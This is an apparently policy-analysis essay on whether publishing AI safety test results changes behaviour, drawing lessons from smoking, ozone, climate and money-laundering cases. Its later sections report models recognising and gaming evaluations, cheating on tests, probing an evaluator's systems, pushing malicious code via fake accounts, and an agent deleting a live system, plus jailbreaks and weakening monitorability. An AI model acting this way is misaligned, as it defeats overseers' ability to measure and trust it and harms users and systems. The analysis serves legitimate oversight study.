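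Americans' beliefs about smoking changed faster than their smoking habits. The share who believed that smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% by 1968. Some of that rise probably came before the report, because newspapers had covered the research since the early 1950s. But in every Gallup survey from 1941 to 1974, at least 40% of Americans had smoked in the past week, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When the US Surgeon General Shocked Americans by Announcing That Smoking Kills*. By 2024, Gallup's figure had fallen to 11%.

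It is hard to tell how much of this fall came from information and how much from taxes and bans. The best clue comes from 1964, when Americans had the report but no new federal restrictions. Cigarette sales per adult fell by about 3% that year, but recovered more than half of that loss by 1966. The report alone seems to have had a small and mostly temporary effect on smoking.

Repeated messages may have done more. From 1967, broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements also had to carry warnings against smoking. Annual sales fell from about 4,280 cigarettes per adult in 1967 to just under 4,000 in 1970. When the advertisements went off the air in 1971, broadcasters no longer had to run the warnings, and sales rose again for a few years. Because the advertisements and the requirement to run warnings ended together, the effect of each can't be separated in these figures.

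The report's effect is even harder to isolate in later decades. Someone who quit smoking in 1995 might have done so because of fear of cancer, the price of cigarettes or a smoking ban at the office. Tobacco laws also depended partly on information about the health risks, since voters are more willing to tax cigarettes if they believe that smoking kills people. A study that credited the full effect of taxes to the taxes alone would therefore underestimate what the report achieved.

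### Ozone: a treaty that governments kept tightening

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. This layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. The United States banned CFCs in most sprays in 1978, but a 1985 international agreement required no cuts. That year British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and about 150 scientists were finishing an international assessment of the ozone layer.

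Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, 13 years after the original warning. It required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. A shared assessment of the chemistry was enough for negotiators to agree on this moderate first step, although they did not yet have proof that CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

The stronger evidence came after governments had agreed the original CFC cuts, which would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine in the atmosphere. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the populated northern hemisphere, and that CFCs were the likely cause of the Antarctic loss. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

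The treaty already required its members to review their controls at least every four years in light of new scientific, technical and economic assessments. The scientific panel's chairs can also raise urgent findings at the members' meetings, according to the World Meteorological Organization's notice *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026). Another panel advises on which uses of a chemical have a substitute and how soon industry could switch. Governments therefore received advice about remedies as well as harm, whereas the 1964 smoking committee did not advise on remedies.

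Several things made agreement easier than usual. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market. Those companies could develop substitutes and hoped to sell them at a higher price. DuPont supported international limits in 1986 and announced a full phase-out in March 1988, although some European producers resisted for longer. American officials estimated that the treaty's health benefits would far exceed its costs, whereas the rail regulator had estimated that the costs of positive train control would exceed its benefits.

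The treaty also discouraged countries from staying outside to make cheap CFCs and sell them to everyone else. Members agreed not to buy CFCs from non-members, so an outsider lost customers each time another country joined. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money towards the cost of switching. Every country in the world has now ratified the treaty.

If current policies continue, the ozone layer should recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Governments have since amended the same treaty to restrict a group of substitutes that do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. WMO reports that 164 parties have ratified the amendment, which should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century.

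This is the best result of any case here, but it took a binding treaty, which governments revised as the science improved, because scientists alone could not have stopped factories from making CFCs.

### Climate: agreed science and rising emissions

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988, tries to inform policy without prescribing it. Its scientists can report how fast emissions would have to fall to limit warming to 1.5°C, but not whether governments should make those cuts or who should pay for them. The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel on AI follow the same rule.

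Government delegates approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line. The procedure is slow and gives oil exporters a chance to soften the wording. But once a government has approved a sentence, it is awkward for that government to dispute it at the next negotiation.

IPCC reports came out shortly before the main climate agreements of 1992, 1997 and 2015. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits, but only for richer countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target. The 2015 Paris Agreement covers nearly every country because each chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990.

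Emissions might have risen further without the assessments, but the increase still shows how little a shared account of the facts can do when the remedy is expensive. Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, thousands of companies and many governments earn money from them, and no climate treaty restricts trade with countries that don't join.

### A committee that the British government must answer

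Britain gave its climate advisers a stronger role in lawmaking. The Climate Change Act 2008, which Parliament passed almost unanimously, set a long-term target for cutting emissions. It also required the government to set a carbon budget, or limit on emissions, for each five-year period about 12 years ahead. The Act created the Climate Change Committee, a small group of independent experts, to recommend the level of each budget. Ministers may choose a different level, but they must publish their reasons.

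The committee also reports to Parliament by the end of June each year on whether the country is on course. The government must reply by mid-October, whereas Andy Burnham had no duty to answer AISI's letter.

Governments set the first six carbon budgets at the levels the committee recommended. In May 2019 it advised a target of net zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament made that target law in less than two months. Ministers have been slower to adopt policies that would meet the targets. In July 2024 the committee found credible plans for only a third of the cuts needed to reach the 2030 target. Ministers risk losing more votes by telling people how to heat their homes than by setting a distant target.

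Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021), in *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates*, collected every mention of the committee in parliamentary proceedings from 2008 to 2018. All the major parties used the committee's analysis to hold the government to account and to argue for more ambitious policy, and they did so increasingly over the decade. The committee came up in debates on energy and flood defences as well as carbon budgets. The researchers looked for evidence that ministers quoted it merely to justify decisions they had already made, and found little. They concluded that the committee served mainly as a trusted source of information and sometimes promoted its own policies.

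The study is good evidence that politicians listened to the committee, but mentions in debate can't show how much it reduced emissions. British emissions have roughly halved since 1990, partly because gas replaced coal in the 1990s, long before the committee existed.

More than 40 countries now have climate advisory bodies, according to the Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies*. Chan, Averchenkova and Keuschnigg find signs of useful influence in a range of them, but setting up a council does not guarantee influence. ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses* reports that Denmark manages climate policy through agreements between political parties, and that researchers thought its council had little influence.

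The British committee also has indirect support from the courts. It can't sue the government, but others can, because the carbon budgets are law. In 2022 and 2024, in cases brought by environmental groups, the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting the budgets were unlawful. Ministers may respect the committee's advice partly because the budgets turn it into a legal limit.

The Act is still in force, but the cross-party support that Averchenkova and colleagues described has gone. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party wins a majority at the next general election (Ward, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*, 2025). The Conservative MP Andrew Bowie was due to propose a repeal bill on 2 September 2026 (UK Parliament, *Ten Minute Rule Motion*, 2026). Bills introduced under the ten minute rule seldom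 become law.

Reform UK, which Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) describes as a major force in British politics, also opposes the net zero target. *Beyond climate change denial?* (de Quay, 2026) found louder rejection of climate science at the party's 2026 conference than before, alongside real concern about nature and farming. A duty to respond to an adviser can make ministers explain themselves for as long as Parliament keeps the duty, but it doesn't protect the adviser from a majority that no longer wants the advice.

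### The grey list: no fines, but nervous banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets international standards for preventing money laundering and terrorist financing. Teams of experts from other countries and international organisations review each country's laws and how well they work, but the FATF cannot fine a country or close a bank.

A country with serious weaknesses usually gets about a year to address them. If it fails to, FATF may agree an action plan with its government and put the country on a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list, which is updated three times a year. A separate black list contains only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. FATF asks other governments to take measures against the first two, such as restricting dealings with their banks.

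FATF's *grey list* (2026) states that FATF does not call for enhanced checks on the countries listed, and that its standards do not envisage banks cutting off whole classes of customers. Banks may do so anyway, because extra checks cost money, a customer in a small country may bring in little profit, and no bank wants to explain to its regulator why it ignored a public warning.

In June 2024, Monaco committed to an action plan to get off the list. Over the next two years it gave its financial intelligence unit more resources, applied tougher penalties and seized more property it suspected came from crime. FATF removed it in October 2026, along with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA. That left 18 countries and territories on the list.

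By October 2024 FATF had publicly identified 112 countries and territories with weak systems, and 85 of them (76%) had made the required reforms and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence service. That is a high rate of compliance for an organisation without enforcement power.

### How much does a listing cost?

The best-known estimate of the cost comes from an International Monetary Fund paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021). It used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on dozens of mostly emerging and developing economies, and found that foreign money coming into a country was lower by 7.6% of GDP, on average, around the time the country was listed. A country with a quarterly GDP of $10 billion would therefore receive about $760 million less.

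A country's other problems might both scare off investors and lead to its listing, which makes the effect of the listing itself hard to isolate. Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 possible control variables, far too many to use at once, and used a machine-learning method to keep only those that best predicted either the inflows or the listing. The 95% confidence interval for their estimate of the listing's effect ran from 4.6% to 10.5% of GDP.

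That range understates the uncertainty. Listings made up only about 0.7% of the observations, and the estimate shrank to 4.8% when Kida and Paetzold looked only at the quarters closest to each listing. In their data, inflows also recovered after the initial fall.

A newer paper, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), estimates a smaller fall in inflows of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million in the same example. The study was designed to measure only the effect of the formal listing, after banks had already reacted to the evaluation, so a lower figure is not surprising. It also found that only 40% to 70% of the loss reversed after a country left the list; banks take longer to rebuild a relationship than to end one.

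One group repeated an earlier analysis with a fuller record of listings and found no significant link between listing and bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. One possible reason is that banks can buy detailed information about individual clients, which is more useful to them than a label on a whole country. The average effect is probably negative but much smaller than 7.6%.

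The list could still work even if being listed costs a country little money, because a government that fears losing investors may reform before any leave. But if the threat depends on people overestimating the financial harm, it may weaken as they learn more.

### Ticking boxes and unequal burdens

Leaving the list shows that a government has satisfied FATF's reviewers, but not that money laundering has fallen. Lagarda and Verastegui did not test whether it fell. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates that authorities worldwide intercept only 0.1% to 1.1% of illicit funds, although these estimates leave out any crime that the rules deter.

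Critics think some governments do just enough to pass a review. FATF removed Turkey from its grey list in June 2024. *Turkey delisting exposes financial watchdog's blind spot* (2024), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued that Turkey had met the technical requirements without seriously enforcing them against people who finance terrorism. The article concerns one politically charged case, but some carmakers responded to crash tests in a similar way, by strengthening only the side of the car that testers hit.

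Critics also complain that the list hurts poor countries most. Afronomicslaw's *Grey-Listing, Global Anti-Money Laundering Regulation and the Classic Divide* points out that Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Japan, all leading suppliers of financial secrecy, had never been listed for failing to meet the standards. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, donors such as the World Bank may slow or suddenly stop payments to a listed country. When they do, people who had nothing to do with money laundering lose services.

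FATF has partly accepted this criticism. In October 2024 it announced that it would give priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It would normally leave out the least developed countries unless they posed a significant risk. FATF (2024) said the change could halve the number of countries with little administrative capacity on its lists. Tom Keatinge of RUSI, a British security think tank, wanted FATF to go further and hold the financial centres that handle illicit money to higher standards (RUSI, *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries*, 2024).

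### What made governments act?

| Case | Agreed facts? | Cheap remedy? | Duty to answer? | Costs from third parties? | Binding action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US smoking | Among scientists; the industry disputed them | Warnings were; broader limits were not | No | Few at first | Warnings within 2 years, broadcast ban after 7 |
| Ozone | Enough to start, stronger after 1987 | Yes | Regular reviews | Lost trade for non-members | 13 years from first warning to treaty |
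| Global climate | Yes | No | Countries must submit targets | Few | Limits for some rich countries in 1997, none for all |
| UK climate | Yes, until recently | Targets yes, policies often not | Yes | Court cases | Law created the committee |
| Money laundering | Disputed in some cases | Depends on the country | Action plan and progress reports | Possible loss of investment | Reforms often take 2 years or more |

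Agreement on the facts was not enough by itself in any of these cases. Governments had better evidence on climate change in 2015 than on ozone in 1987, but they did less in response. The cost of the remedy explains more of this difference than the quality of the evidence does. This is a reason for caution about using the ozone treaty as a model for other problems, because few dangerous products are as easy to replace.

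A duty to answer seems to work best for decisions a minister can make alone, such as setting a target, and less well for policies many voters would notice. Pressure from third parties, such as banks, affects governments that would ignore a report, and it needs no new law. But banks respond to their own risks, so they may punish a poor country with little money laundering more than a rich one with a lot.

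Only a handful of companies make frontier AI, as was the case with CFCs. Some remedies are also fairly cheap, such as reporting incidents or strengthening filters, but a company that holds back a more capable model could lose its lead. The G20 compact that Burnham has proposed would therefore probably win agreement on reporting and safeguards more easily than on limits to what companies may build. Insurers, cloud providers and large customers could also act as banks do with the grey list, by asking for an institute's test results before they deal with a developer. They would need results that are simple enough to use, and a reason to fear the consequences of ignoring them.

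## How does oversight by publication fail?

For a published finding to matter, an institute needs a model to test, a sound way to measure it and the freedom to publish the result. Someone then has to act on that result. In 2026, problems arose with all four. Some are easy to fix, for example by announcing which models an institute has not seen. But more publishing probably won't help if everyone believes a warning and still doesn't act on it.

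### Testers lose access

In September 2026 news broke that the US government had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had tested them. It had already restricted foreign access in June, when it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, including those on Anthropic's own staff, partly because of a jailbreak that it thought adversaries might exploit. Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid the difficulty of complying, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The ban was temporary, but University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) concluded from it that the American government can withdraw models that other countries rely on.

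| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved American organisations, without giving it to AISI first |
| The same week | AISI tested OpenAI's Astra model |
| 22 September | Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 24 September | The White House's request became public |
| 25 September | A British official confirmed it |
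| 11 October | A newspaper reported that the White House had dropped the request |

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which it had never done before with a model of this kind (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The decision raised fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The explanation came out two weeks later. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and another company to wait, and Anthropic appeared to have agreed (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

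The stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners got the models. A senior official also gave the reason that "they're American companies and this has been our policy". The security argument has some force, because a model that finds flaws in software is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them. But it justifies only delaying partners' access, not denying it. If a company launches a model as soon as the American review ends, AISI has no time to test it before the public gets it. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models were released this way.

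The dispute lasted 17 days from the first press report to the report of the reversal, which The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) attributed to the Telegraph. AISI went without Mythos 5.1 for longer, because the model launched more than three weeks before the request became public. Access seems to have returned, since AISI had results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by late November.

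Whittlestone and Clark's original idea was that officials should test what any customer can buy. That would have covered Opus 5.5 after its launch, but not Mythos 5.1, which only approved American organisations could use. A British law requiring access to every model on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1 either.

AISI can always say which models it has not seen, so that nobody mistakes its silence for approval. De Zoete did acknowledge the missing Anthropic model, but Jones reported that the Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

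### The American centre goes quiet

The American centre still gets models from companies but now tells the public much less about them. In June 2026 officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out Trump's new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The centre was to continue testing in private. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the pause intensified a debate in Washington over who should assess powerful AI.

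The administration has kept other parts of its testing private. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by 10 September. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government that month. But Cairncross's office later refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The public therefore doesn't know how the government tests American models or what it finds.

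The centre, now called CAISSI, also lost two directors in 2026. The government fired one within days of hiring them in April. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, is now also acting director. In October the White House planned to bring in three of CAISSI's senior officials, who would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the head of its science office. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, Reuters reported. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News).

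Critics told the news agency that the centre might change or tone down its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that moving closer to the president could bring it more prominence, and perhaps more money than its $10 million a year. The second view has some merit, because a small centre inside a measurement agency can't do much with an alarming result, whereas the White House can get a company to change its plans just by asking. In the summer, OpenAI temporarily limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers at the administration's request (Newsday, 2026). No institute is publicly known to have achieved as much by publishing.

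But private advice works only if the people who receive it want to act. If they don't, nobody else knows that there was anything to act on, and the lack of a published warning no longer means that a model is probably safe. The centre could both advise the White House and inform the public if it had publication dates that officials could not cancel. Bills to put the centre into law might provide them. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

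### Depending on the companies

AISI needs access to AI companies' models, and it also hires their former staff. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Star, reports that the institute's staff include former OpenAI and Google employees. This leaves AISI open to the charge of capture, meaning that a watchdog comes to serve the industry it watches. Even without bribery, a tester has a reason to soften a report if they hope to get the company's next model or may want a job there.

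Some of AISI's choices are consistent with this criticism. Its Trends Report doesn't compare named developers, and AISI has told companies that it doesn't seek to impose requirements on them. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, the journalist Ros Taylor (2026) described AISI as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder.

AISI's critical findings are evidence against capture, though some are stronger than others. Its report on the July incident with Mythos 5 is weak evidence, because GitHub already knew about the incident and it would have been hard to hide. When the two organisations studied the incident, AISI also disagreed with Anthropic about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). That is stronger evidence, because AISI had less need to disagree.

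The report on GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that AISI does not put its access to models ahead of publishing. Without the report, hardly anyone outside AISI and OpenAI would have known that this model made more supply-chain attacks in simulations than its predecessors. AISI published the finding on 28 September, four days after the news that it might lose early access to OpenAI's models. It would probably have waited if keeping that access had been its priority.

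AISI could still have a milder bias, since the public can't see what it chose to leave out. Refusing to hire from industry would reduce the bias, but AISI would also lose much of its skill. The Star's article describes four experts using a custom algorithm to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax, and few people outside AI companies know how to trick a chatbot that way.

AISI could rely less on what companies choose to share. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) drew on 14 expert interviews to identify evidence that investigators can collect without a company's cooperation. They can gather conversations that users post online, watch for AI systems making unexpected connections to outside computers, and compare what an agent tells its operators with what it does. Bollinger and colleagues thought that steady funding from outside the industry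 would help this work most. They also accepted that public evidence can't reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because companies hold much of the most useful data.

### The measurement is wrong

An independent institute with full access can still get the wrong answer, partly because models may recognise a test and behave differently in it. This is why the disagreement between AISI and Anthropic matters. Test scores would look the same whether the newer models behaved well because of better training or because they knew they were being tested, but users are safer in the first case and may be no safer in the second.

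The error can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of situations that it takes to be real, but never in one that it recognises as a test. If it recognises 85% of tests, as GPT-6.2 Astra did with AISI's, it will misbehave in only

0.15 × 0.20 = 3%

of them. The error can also run the other way. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and attacked them, so some models may behave worse in a test than they would elsewhere.

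Models also cheat in evaluations, which makes their scores hard to interpret. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can solve the problem, but it may have shown a more worrying skill. AISI built an automated monitor to count cheating in its evaluations, and treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases. In one cyber test, which AISI had accidentally made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, and set off a security alert (AI Security Institute).

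To catch such behaviour, testers often have one AI model read another's actions and the text in which it reasons about what to do next. The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews and other research to warn that monitoring AI systems would probably get harder. Test results AISI published in December showed that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some of them faster than Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had expected in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

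If this continues, institutes may also find it harder to tell how often models recognise that they are being tested. A common sign is that the model mentions the test in its written reasoning. A future model that reasoned without writing would not give this sign, so the measured rate of recognition could fall while the true rate rose.

There is no complete remedy yet, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats the problem as a research priority. Until then, institutes can publish a model's score together with how often the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested, and check the score against the model's behaviour in ordinary use. They can also correct their methods in public, as AISI did when it changed its procedures after the July incident. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that AISI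 saw the incident as a sign of "a shift in the risk landscape", because agents can now do harm without anyone deliberately misusing them.

### A clean result looks like a certificate

Readers can also take too much comfort from an accurate result. The British government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) promises an authoritative picture of what advanced AI "can and cannot currently do". Tests are much better at showing what a model can do than what it cannot, because one successful attack proves the ability, while repeated failures may only mean that the testers gave the model too little time or the wrong tools. AISI made the same point about Mythos Preview, which was still making progress when it reached its token limit.

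Tests are especially likely to miss rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, a tester would see 100 clean runs about one time in 20, and a model that carries out a million tasks a day would misbehave about 30,000 times a day.

Tests before release also miss faults that depend on where people use a model. Bollinger and colleagues describe an incident in December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was assigned a routine bug to fix. The agent chose to delete the live system and rebuild it as the most efficient solution, and the service was down for 13 hours. The agent was working as designed, so a test for dangerous abilities would probably not have flagged it.

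Governments can add to the false comfort by how they present results. The announcement of the Trends Report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, mentioned that testers could get past the safeguards of every system, but in a sentence that ended "huge strides are being made". Both statements were true, and a hurried reader would probably remember the second.

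An institute can reduce the problem by avoiding words like "pass" and by stating which dangers it did not test for, which version of the model it tested and how long it spent testing. It can also give each result an expiry date, since a company may update the model or its filters the following month.

### Publishing does harm

Some findings are dangerous to publish. A transcript of the anthrax exercise would help a terrorist, but a statement that the safeguards failed would reveal very little. Institutes already separate the two by withholding their most hazardous questions and answers. The difficult cases are in between, such as AISI's method for producing jailbreaks automatically, which companies need in order to test their defences but attackers could copy.

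According to Gizmodo, officials paused the American centre's reports amid growing worry that people might use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the centre then released assessments of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. If such reports help attackers, the centre should have withheld these first, because attackers can run those models without any filters.

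A warning about a model can also advertise it. A company that calls its model too dangerous for general release is telling customers that the model is powerful, and an institute that confirms this makes the claim more credible. A criminal could also use AISI's comparisons of open-weight models to find out which one attacks networks best for the money. But the criminal could learn that in a few days of trying the models, while a hospital doesn't have the time or staff to test them. Publishing therefore probably helps defenders more than criminals, as long as it comes with advice defenders can use.

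People may also stop listening after too many warnings, even if most are correct. Suppose an institute issues 20 warnings and 15 are correct. If companies repair 10 of those 15 faults before anyone exploits them, the public sees harm after only five warnings, and the other 15 look like false alarms even though only five were. The institute will look even less accurate if its warnings lead companies to repair more of the faults in time.

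There is little sign of such fatigue over AI so far. Jones reports that finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about an earlier Mythos model, and in November ABC News described public anxiety as still growing. Repetition doesn't always weaken a warning. American cigarette sales fell while broadcasters had to run regular warnings about smoking. An institute can protect its reputation by reporting what happened after each warning, including any repairs, so that people don't mistake an averted danger for a false alarm.

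### Everyone believes the warning and nobody acts

A warning can be correct, public and widely believed, and still change nothing. Imagine two AI companies competing for profits of £20 billion. If both hold back a risky new model, or both press on, they share the profits equally. If only one presses on, it gets everything. Each company that presses on adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which would cost each of them £100 billion. Pressing on therefore adds £5 billion to each company's expected losses. The first company can expect the following, in billions of pounds:

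| | Rival holds back | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 10 | −5 |
| Company presses on | 15 | 0 |

Pressing on is better in both columns, so both companies do it. Each ends up with nothing, although each could have had £10 billion if both had held back.

If the two companies had originally believed that each would add only 2 points to the risk, and a published finding convinced them that the figure was 5, pressing on would become much less attractive but would still be the better choice. It brings a company £10 billion more in profit whatever its rival does, so the company will hold back only if it thinks its own share of the risk is above 10 points. The example leaves out harm to other people, which would strengthen the case for holding back but which neither company pays for.

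Real companies have other motives, but these can lead to the same decision. Managers who think their rivals are careless may press on to keep the most careful company in front.

Statements by two Anthropic researchers in September 2026 fit this account. Jacob Coxon, who was resigning, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, answered that the company was trying its best. But he also put the chance that AI could kill everyone in the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence (Jones). Two people's posts can't prove why a company acts as it does, but these suggest that Anthropic keeps building for some reason other than ignorance of the danger.

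Governments face a similar problem, because each may fear that another country will take the lead. Companies also lobby governments. The American executive order originally gave agencies 90 days to review a model before release, but the review period reportedly shrank to 30 days after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Chatham House also points out that a restriction just before release doesn't slow development at the frontier, so even 90 days might not have slowed anyone down much.

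This also helps to explain why companies repair jailbreaks that institutes report but are not known to have cancelled a release because of a published finding. A repair costs little and gives rivals no advantage. Institutes can make larger steps, such as delaying a release, somewhat easier, because a company is more likely to wait if someone it trusts can confirm that its competitors are waiting too. They can also estimate how long developers could wait before open-weight models catch up. AISI found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber skills, so the leading closed developers could probably all delay a release by two months and still be ahead.

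Companies would still be tempted to cheat. In the example, pressing on is worth £5 billion more to a company than holding back, whatever its rival does, so an additional cost above £5 billion would reverse the decision. Customers and insurers could impose part of that cost if they took an institute's findings seriously, but only a government could impose a fine.

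## What do enforceable rules add, and how can the two be combined?

Enforceable rules can make a company do things that competition discourages, such as handing over an unreleased model, admitting to an embarrassing incident or cancelling a launch. Britain has no such rules for frontier models. On 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety.

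The MPs called AISI's work "invaluable". But they pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

### Which gaps could publication fill?

Filling six of the ten gaps requires a law. Publication could partly fill the other four: defining acceptable risk, checking safety claims, getting safety evidence before release, and preparing for irreversible releases.

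| Gap in the UK framework | What publication could do | What needs a law |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Set out thresholds, using AISI's evidence | Making companies respect them |
| Access to models | Name the models AISI has not seen | Compelling access |
| Independent checks of safety claims | Report tests of products already on sale | Checking claims about unreleased models |
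| Internal use, training and containment | Very little, because outsiders can't see it | Inspections and minimum standards |
| Safety evidence before release | Draw attention to companies that offer none | Requiring it from every company |
| Incident reporting | Spread the lessons of known incidents | Making companies report |
| Power to stop a release | Warn users | Stopping it |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Assess a model before its weights come out | Delaying or preventing the release |
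| Liability and redress | Provide evidence that a company knew of a fault | A right to compensation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Nothing | Protection from dismissal and lawsuits |

Ministers could define acceptable risk without new legislation. For example, they could announce that no model on sale should help a novice make a biological weapon, and AISI could report which models don't meet that standard. AISI can't choose the threshold itself, because whether a 1% risk is worth taking is a political judgement. The MPs thought the government must make such decisions, because it answers to Parliament.

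Incident reporting is harder to keep voluntary. If one developer publishes 20 incidents and its rival publishes none, customers can't tell whether the rival is safer or just doesn't report its incidents, so the honest company may lose business. A law requiring both to report removes that disadvantage. In September, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Commons science committee chair Chi Onwurah asked the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

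That month, the minister told Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). The committee wants to combine several interventions. It suggested that Britain may need targeted laws, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, and thought none would be enough alone.

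### What four existing laws compel

The EU's AI Act goes furthest in making rules enforceable. Its rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Companies had been required to follow them for a year before that, but the European Commission could not punish those that didn't. Its AI Office can now demand documents and information, require access to a model and test it, and order a company to correct faults. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that it can also have a model taken off the market.

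Three American states have narrower laws. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's follow in 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Law | Enforceable from | What developers must do | Can officials compel a test? | Specific power to stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2026 | Document their models; for the riskiest models, also assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents | Yes | Yes, including withdrawal from the market |
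| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | No, but an outside auditor must check the developer | No |

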